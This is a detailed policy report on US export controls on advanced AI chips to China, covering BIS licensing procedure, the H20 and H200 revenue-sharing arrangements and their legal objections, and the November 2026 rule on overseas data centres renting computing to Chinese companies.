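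The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, which would have brought the rule back into effect. BIS filed an extension with the Federal Register at 4:15 p.m. on November 5 and published it on November 9, moving the end date to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension or its length, although DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the truce. BIS also classed the extension as not significant, so it did not need the White House review required for significant rules.

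A formal suspension gives companies more certainty than a promise not to enforce, because the restrictions have no legal force while it lasts. Unless BIS acts again, the suspension will end in January and the 50% test will return without any new rule. BIS has received public comments on the Affiliates Rule but did not consider them when it extended the suspension, and says it will do so in later rulemaking. A company that wants to be ready therefore needs to maintain a system for tracing ownership, even though the rule may change or never return.

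### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

In its press release for the data-centre rule, BIS (2026) said that the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, and the Treasury had written the text and directed the work. BIS did not explain why it included this statement.

The statement is unusual because BIS normally presents its rules as its own work. Other agencies often shape the rules, but ECRA does not name the Treasury among the departments to consult. The Treasury mainly runs financial sanctions and reviews foreign investment with other agencies.

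Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month and returned on November 23. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip diversion.

Who drafted the rule does not affect its legal force, since BIS issued it under its own authority. It does matter to companies that want changes, because they must send comments to BIS, whose staff are also the listed contacts for questions, even though BIS has said that others wrote the text and directed the work. Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider raising concerns with agencies directly as well as through the comment process. It also called some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects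 "contestable".

### Speed against predictability

The strongest reason for BIS to act without notice is to prevent stockpiling. If it had proposed its chip limits and waited for comments, Chinese buyers could have bought as many chips as Nvidia could deliver before the limits took effect. Private letters are also useful when a public explanation would itself do harm, for example by drawing attention to a way around an AI model's safeguards.

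Under this process, mistakes come to light only after a rule takes effect. The 2022 chip rule left companies unsure how to count an "operation", and BIS fixed this a year later. Frequent changes also make investment harder. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and its owner cannot easily redesign it around a rule that applies four days after BIS announces it.

ECRA calls for rules that are flexible as well as "transparent, predictable, and timely." BIS quoted those words when it gave companies four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule. The delay gave industry and foreign governments time to object and allowed a new administration to drop the rule before anyone had to comply. An official who wants a policy to last could reasonably conclude that putting it into effect immediately is safer.

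Stockpiling does not explain how BIS withdrew the rule, however, because a clear statement of which provisions would survive seems hard to abuse. BIS could have published a short suspension in May 2025, as it did for the Affiliates Rule six months later, and spared companies much of the confusion.

### Where a change first appears

A planned rule may first appear in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of upcoming regulations, which normally comes out twice a year. Each entry has a Regulation Identifier Number that stays with the rule through later stages. The November 2026 rule's number is 0694-AK50. The agenda's dates are often wrong, and an agency can issue a rule that never appeared there.

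The White House review office publishes a list of the draft rules it is examining, with each draft's title and arrival date but not its text. A BIS rule on this list may be weeks or days from release. Rules that BIS classes as not significant, such as the latest extension for the Affiliates Rule, do not need this review.

The full text usually appears first on public inspection or on BIS's website. According to BIS's *Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the advance copy of the AI Diffusion Rule went up on January 10, 2025, five days before publication. Searches for newer rules should include "super intelligence" as well as "artificial intelligence", because a 2026 executive order replaced the older term and the November rule refers to "SI semiconductors".

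After a rule is published, companies and foreign governments submit comments to a public docket (BIS-2026-0628 for the November rule). These comments often contain the most detailed account of how a rule works in practice. Commenters can ask BIS to keep business secrets confidential, so the public versions may leave out sales figures and customer names.

"Is informed" letters appear in none of these places, and the public usually learns of them from the recipient. Companies listed on U.S. stock exchanges must tell investors about events that matter to their finances, so Nvidia disclosed its 2022 letter and its 2025 letter about the H20. A private company has no such duty, and a listed one may stay silent if the affected sales are small.

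The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on January 10, 2027, and comments on the data-centre rule close on January 19. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, less than a month after comments close, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

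## How a licence to sell AI chips to China is decided

A company that wants to sell a controlled AI chip to China applies to BIS through an online system. BIS has 90 calendar days from registering the application to settle it or pass it to the president. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can object, and each can appeal if BIS overrules it.

### From filing to the president

The procedure goes back to *Executive Order 12981* (1995), which let the three departments review any application, according to a White House message to Congress. When Congress passed ECRA, it endorsed this procedure and urged the commerce secretary to decide most cases within 30 days, but both statements appear in the U.S. Code only as the nonbinding "sense of Congress". The working deadlines are in BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*.

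| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a BIS official | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
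| President | The president | 5 to appeal | 90 |

During the first nine days, BIS checks that the applicant has classified the chip correctly and supplied the right documents. It then either decides the case itself or sends the file to the other departments. Each can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a legal basis, and one that doesn't reply within 30 days counts as having no objection.

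The State Department's recommendation carries the same formal weight as those of Defense and Energy. If the departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, a BIS official, considers their views but does not have to follow the majority, and so can approve a sale that State opposes. State then has five days to appeal through a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. On the next two bodies, Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have one vote each, so State needs support from other departments. Only the secretary of state can take the department's objection to the Review Board and then to the president.

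The process can take much longer than 90 days because the count pauses while BIS checks a buyer abroad, while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government, or during any delay the applicant agrees to. The regulation also sets no deadline for the president.

### What a change of review policy does

Under a presumption of denial, a department that objects to a sale need only cite the presumption. According to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers describe such a policy as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, the department has to find a problem with the particular chip, buyer or use.

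When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom prepare applications they expect BIS to deny. BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That looks very low for a process that requires sales records, laboratory tests and details of a customer's security. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned clients about the cost of collecting the information in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

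### The H20 and the 15% payment

In the two best-known cases, the president announced the outcome and the licensing system then had to carry it out. The first case began in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Because the H20 was made only for China, Nvidia could not easily sell its stock elsewhere. It warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion and recorded $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on April 27.

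In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. BIS had imposed the licence requirement by letter, so it did not need to amend a published rule. In August, President Trump disclosed that the licences would cost Nvidia 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip. Trump said he had wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something". Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

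The arrangement produced very little trade. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, avoided saying directly whether the government was granting the licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million. A Wall Street estimate cited by the Tax Policy Center had put government revenue from the deal at about $2 billion.

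### The rule of January 15, 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. His post, reproduced on the blog MishTalk, excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Five weeks later, BIS put the decision into effect with a rule in the Federal Register that requires a chip's TPP to be less than 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth to be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

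| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Below both ceilings |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Below both ceilings |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both ceilings |

These figures use the manufacturers' published specifications. The H200 is about 25% below each ceiling, while the B200 exceeds the TPP ceiling by 71% and the bandwidth ceiling by 23%. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP ceiling, so BIS probably set that ceiling to let it qualify. The proposed B30A would also exceed the TPP ceiling, with a TPP above 28,800. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

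Staying within the ceilings only makes a chip eligible. BIS also limited the policy to products already on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify several other points.

The total TPP of all units of a product sent to China and Macau can be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the units shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the limit by the number of units shipped, which gives the same result if every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users since the chip's launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.

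The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay any American order, including orders for its other advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users. Before export, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States to confirm their specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, but it must choose the sample itself.

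The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include nearly every customer. The buyer also needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on the chips with users not listed in the application.

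The laboratory can verify a chip's speed, but much of the information about the chip's use comes from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications and can choose its own methods.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments directly from Taiwan and sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still face a presumption of denial. Under the rules as written, Alibaba would have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

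### How an export payment became an import duty

Requiring the chips to be tested in and exported from the United States gave the government a way to collect its 25%, because chips from Taiwan become imports when they arrive for testing. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

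The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add other uses. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for other countries. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The export rule requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which appears to stop companies from avoiding the duty by testing in a foreign-trade zone, since customs law treats those zones as outside that territory.

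Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, concluded that the economic effect closely resembles that of an export tax. If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, the government would collect $600 million on sales of $2.4 billion.

### The legal objections

ECRA's ban on fees in connection with licence applications is the most direct obstacle. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), former BIS official Thea Kendler called the authority for the 15% arrangement "murky", even if the arrangement was a side deal outside the licensing process. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argued that the 25% duty has the same flaw because the government had only moved collection from the licensing office to customs.

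The government can reply that the duty comes from a different law and that a company pays it on imported chips whether or not BIS is considering an application. The duty would not apply to an H200 made in the United States, and a company that applied for a licence but never shipped any chips would owe nothing. However, BIS requires the chips to enter the country, which weakens this argument.

The second objection is that the Constitution's Export Clause bars the federal government from taxing exports. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to charges closely tied to exporting, including taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports. Dong acknowledged that the clause might not protect the H20, which went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. The argument is stronger for the H200, which goes through an American laboratory on its way to China.

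Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offered a defence of the 15% payment in Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025). He cited a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court let the government apply a general income tax to a company's export earnings. The case seems a poor precedent because the 15% payment applied only to certain chips that two companies sold to one country. The government may also charge exporters for services, but the Cato Institute's *Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* expressed doubt that the payment counted as such a charge. A percentage of the chips' value has little to do with the cost of reviewing a licence.

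Critics also question the use of Section 232, which allows a president to "adjust the imports" of a product. The administration's security finding was that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but chips that pass through a laboratory on their way to China do not meet American demand. The Congressional Research Service suggested a court might see the policy as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs, the reverse of what the law authorises. Supporters can answer that the duty encourages companies to make chips in the United States, that Section 232 does authorise tariffs, and that courts have traditionally deferred somewhat to presidents under it. The broad exemptions for chips that Americans use weaken this defence.

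The courts may never settle these questions. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because even if it won, the government could refuse its licences. Two shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they sought its records rather than an end to the payments. Dong listed other possible plaintiffs, including cloud providers, AI companies and some states. In her view, chip companies that compete with Nvidia in China, such as Huawei, have the most straightforward claim.

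### What reached China

The licences that BIS had granted by May 2026 led to few deliveries at first because Beijing required its own approval for every purchase. In mid-July, an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported, citing the Financial Times, that the two companies had since received about 10,000 H200s each. The American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company, and Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

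Nvidia said that the licences had attracted little interest and that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Prices suggest that Chinese companies did want the chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing was holding back purchases to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

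Licensed sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, and had left them out of its forecast. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

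Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is the best-documented reason for Nvidia to stop selling H200 chips to China, since the company had little reason to add to the stock in Hong Kong. But that refusal was months old, and sales had just grown. In the days before the halt, Huang resigned, BIS issued its rule on overseas data centres, and Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Caution in Washington may therefore have played a part, though Nvidia has not confirmed it.

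Nvidia also had a bigger opportunity in China that did not depend on these licences. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. The cards' combined list price exceeded $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales that quarter.

### Whether such sales make sense

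The best argument for selling the H200 is that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Huawei could use the income to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers would write their software for those chips instead of Nvidia's. Huang, back as chief executive, was still defending licensed sales on these grounds in early December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Licensed sales also let the government know who has the chips, unlike smuggling.

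Beijing has tried to help domestic manufacturers by turning away chips that Chinese companies want, which gives this argument some support. But it also suggests that sales will do little to keep China dependent. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should favour Chinese processors for running them. China would then get American chips for training, where its own are weakest, while Huawei kept much of its protected market.

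The case against sales is that computing power is scarce in China and the H200 is better than anything Chinese companies make. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all. The quantities are also large. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about 12 times the computing power that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like India to import over three years.

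Analysts disagree about whether the sales would leave American buyers short of chips. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the H200 does not compete meaningfully for supplies with newer chips such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Dong expected extra H200 production to tighten supplies of both Blackwell and Rubin. The risk is probably greater for Blackwell, because TSMC makes it with a process closely related to the H200's, while Rubin uses a newer one.

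The 25% charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank, argued that officials should decide each application on its national security merits. A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous sale safer, and charging for safe sales makes American chips more expensive relative to Huawei's.

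## Controls on overseas data centres and rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country without a licence. BIS has now restricted this by controlling the chips that go into overseas data centres rather than by redefining renting as an export, and many of the new rule's limits follow from that choice.

### Why renting was legal

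In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written reply to a question about how its rules apply. It concluded that the EAR did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count a foreign customer's use of software on American servers as an export, as long as the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

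The first opinion came more than thirteen years before BIS restricted AI chips. After October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to send an A100 to Shanghai, but an engineer there could still remotely use one in Singapore. A year later, BIS extended the licence requirement to chips that Chinese companies bought for their own data centres abroad. Those companies could still rent chips from an owner headquartered elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports.

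Sometimes an intermediary ran the servers. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cited a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. BIS added Speedmatrix and the Singapore company Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026.

### How much computing Chinese companies rented

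There is no reliable total for the computing power China can access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to Chinese-made chips and rented foreign computing combined. A companion ChinaTalk analysis worked from demand instead of supply and reached almost the same total. The two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the second warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match.

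*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main American cloud companies have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. This is a very loose upper limit on how much China could be renting from them, since American AI companies rent much of that capacity. The cloud companies do not publish the Chinese share and, as far as the author knows, do not report it to the government either.

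SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. It expected their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the summer of 2026. Comparisons of chip ownership miss such arrangements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, for example, leaves rented offshore computing out of its totals for China.

Chinese developers' reactions to the new rule also suggest that they relied heavily on rented chips. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

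### Approving operators in advance

BIS first tried vetting the companies that run data centres, through the Data Center Validated End User programme it created in October 2024. Approved operators could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme covered countries where exports of these chips would otherwise need a licence, except countries under an arms embargo.

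The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required applicants to describe their security, explain how much computing each kind of use would need and, normally, list their current and potential customers. They also had to accept inspections by U.S. officials and report to BIS twice a year. The operator's government had to give the U.S. government assurances about safe use. BIS could attach conditions, such as a ban on supplying more than a set amount of computing to companies of concern.

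The programme let BIS see who used the chips, but only where operators had a reason to apply. Malaysia and Singapore were outside the country groups for which exporters needed licences at the time, so an operator there gained little from BIS's approval. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the programme with approvals for worldwide or single-country use, but BIS never enforced that rule.

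### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced AI chips since 2023. The Trump administration has made those licences part of wider deals over investment and security. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run data centres there.

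Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The licences that followed were much smaller.

| Recipient | Announced or reported plan | Approvals announced by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent |
| American companies in the UAE | About 400,000 chips a year | Includes 60,400 A100-equivalents for Microsoft |
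| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | 18,000 GB300s at first, then several hundred thousand chips over five years | Up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent |

The GB300 is a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The Commerce Department made the G42 and Humain approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements that BIS oversees. The UAE had also promised to strengthen its protections against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home.

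Approved chips may not have arrived yet. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. If Microsoft based that comparison on TPP, this equals about 6,800 H100s.

The agreements rely on much the same safeguards as the 2024 programme, but a negotiated deal gives the president more freedom over how many chips are exported. It also lets the US government ask for investment in return, a condition unrelated to data centre security.

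### The two licence requirements of November 2026

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 created two separate requirements, and a shipment can fall under both.

| | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | Supplying chips for a data centre known to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or Macau | Shipping advanced chips to these countries or transferring them within one |
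| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

The data-centre control, in a new section of the EAR (§ 744.24), covers chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and related items, but not HBM sold separately. Chips outside 3A090, such as the H20, therefore appear to fall outside this control, regardless of how many an operator rents out.

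An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the planned use when it ships the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that sells 5,000 B200s to a small Malaysian firm with one large Chinese customer could not safely leave the customer's name off its questionnaire.

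The control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. It also covers indirect access, so the data centre cannot avoid the control by renting to a reseller that serves ByteDance.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Malaysian company that wants to rent H200s to Alibaba therefore faces no presumption of denial, even though Alibaba would face one if it wanted to own the same chips in Malaysia.

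The exception for recommender systems covers the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. However, the chips used for recommender systems can also train a language model.

The five-country control is simpler because it does not depend on the data centre's customers. BIS said the five countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. American companies are exempt if the supplier meets the reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports.

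That exemption does not apply to the data-centre control. An American cloud company can receive 1,000 B200s in Johor without a five-country licence, but if it plans to rent them all to Tencent, their combined 36 million TPP is three times the limit in § 744.24.

### Existing chips and new customers

A data centre could buy chips to serve local banks and later rent them to a Chinese AI company. Section 744.24 treats this as an in-country transfer, so an operator needs a licence before changing a data centre's use in a way that takes it over the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.

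The rule also covers some foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exclude a foreign product if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value, but companies cannot use this exclusion when they know of a prohibited data-centre use.

BIS kept the focus on hardware, so it did not have to claim that remote use is itself an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that many people see a gap in BIS's powers over remote use, which a bill in Congress would fill. Wiley Rein concluded that the new rule narrows the earlier cloud position but does not entirely reverse it. The rule probably leaves data centres inside the United States outside § 744.24, because moving a chip from California to Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country.

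Operators that were already above the limit have a 90-day grace period, until February 17, 2027. Those that continue without a licence after that will "face future export restrictions". These restrictions could affect an operator's future chip purchases, which matters a great deal to a growing cloud company but less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

### What fits under 12 million TPP

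The limit in § 744.24 is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single small buyer import. The number of chips in a given TPP total depends on the chip model.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within the limit | Their combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 758 | about 3,640 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | about 2,660 |
| B300 | about 54,000 | about 222 | about 1,780 |

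These figures use Nvidia's published specifications. The B300 scores higher than the B200 because it is faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mainly to run models. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two chips are about equally fast, so 222 B300s would do a third less 16-bit training than 333 B200s. The H200s have the most combined memory bandwidth, which helps in serving users, so a Chinese customer trying to stay under the limit might choose them even though they are the oldest of the three chips.

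Suppose each of the 758 H200s sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak. Training times would then be as follows:

| Training job | Operations | Time on 758 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 27 days |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 years |
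| The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled models | 10²⁶ | 10 years |

The limit rules out the largest training jobs but allows substantial ones. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, not counting earlier experiments. An H200 has the same 16-bit speed as an H800, so 758 of them could repeat that run in about five months. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one.

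The limit also allows a company to serve many users. At six H200s per copy, 758 chips could hold 126 copies of the 400-billion-parameter model. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, the chips could process about 8 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 tokens each for 800,000 people. That would be a good start for a new company but very little for Tencent or Alibaba.

### Splitting the work

The 12 million TPP limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one cloud service among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

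A customer might still rent just under the limit from several unrelated operators. This would work well for running models because each site can serve its users independently, so ten sites with 758 H200s each could serve ten times as many people as one. Training one large model this way is harder because the sites must keep exchanging results over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. It is also less clear whether the sites count as linked if the customer, rather than the operators, connects them.

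Splitting computing across data centres to stay under the limit would be difficult at the scale Chinese companies have been using. A customer that wanted the equivalent of a million H100s would need more than 1,300 separate data centres. ByteDance's reported cluster with Oracle would exceed the limit about a thousand times over.

The five-country control also makes splitting harder. A local operator in Malaysia needs a licence for advanced chips even if it stays far below 12 million TPP, so BIS can ask about its customers. In Japan or Germany, which are not on the list, a similar operator would need no licence for a small cluster, and BIS might never learn that it had a Chinese customer.

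Operators must also work out whether to count the computing used by several small Chinese customers separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to "companies". Counting all such customers together is safer. Morrison Foerster called the threshold and the method of adding up computing key issues for public comments.

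### The dispute over past deployments

Morrison Foerster called the rule's claims about earlier data-centre projects "contestable." These claims matter because a company that broke the old rules could face penalties even if it stops now.

An operator would argue in its defence that BIS itself had said the EAR did not cover the supply of computing over a network. That defence works for ordinary rentals, but in its May 2025 guidance on AI training, BIS warned that a licence could be needed if an exporter knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for a Chinese customer and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS's earlier opinions also did not excuse false statements about who would own or receive the hardware.

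The 90-day period makes the government's position less clear. If all existing services had been illegal, the government would have had little reason to let them continue while operators applied for licences. The new requirement makes more sense if at least some had been lawful.

### The burden on operators and the five countries

The rule calls for data centres and exporters to investigate whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. Operators may also need to separate Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's to show they are within the limit. Large cloud companies already have billing systems and lawyers for this work. A small operator that rents whole buildings to other cloud companies may not know who the final users are.

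The uncertainty has already affected business. Asian operators have been offering buyers in the United States capacity meant for Chinese customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The evidence came from the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, who did not name the companies.

Malaysia has the most at stake of the five countries. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). A property consultant in Johor said that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to obtain funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but he added that operators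 reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

Malaysia and Singapore arguably belong on the list, since much of the reported renting took place in Southeast Asia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain that way. The list also gives American cloud companies an advantage, because they can receive chips in these countries while local competitors wait for licences. There is a security reason for this exemption, since BIS can more easily demand records from an American company and punish it for lying. But an American operator can also have Chinese customers, as Oracle's business with ByteDance shows.

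Malaysia has chosen to cooperate and has told 117 data-centre projects to comply with the American rules. BIS had warned that it might impose import restrictions or tougher licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status under the export rules.

### Whether BIS can check

BIS can count chips in a building, but an inspector who sees a rack of B200s cannot tell who is using them. One possible answer is an audit of the cloud company's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using cluster allocation logs, bills and usage data to calculate how much computing each customer received:

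Computing used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. The result is a total over time, whereas § 744.24 limits the capacity a data centre provides. A customer renting 758 H200s for a year can do the same total work as one renting 3,032 for three months, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. An audit for the new rule would therefore have to examine how many chips Chinese customers could use at once, as well as the yearly total.

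Under the proposal, the cloud company would compile the records and do the calculation. This could catch careless operators and give honest ones a clear way to show that they comply. It would work less well against an operator that invents customers or accepts a shell company without asking who owns it. BIS would need to compare the records with payments, network traffic and ownership documents, many of which are in other countries.

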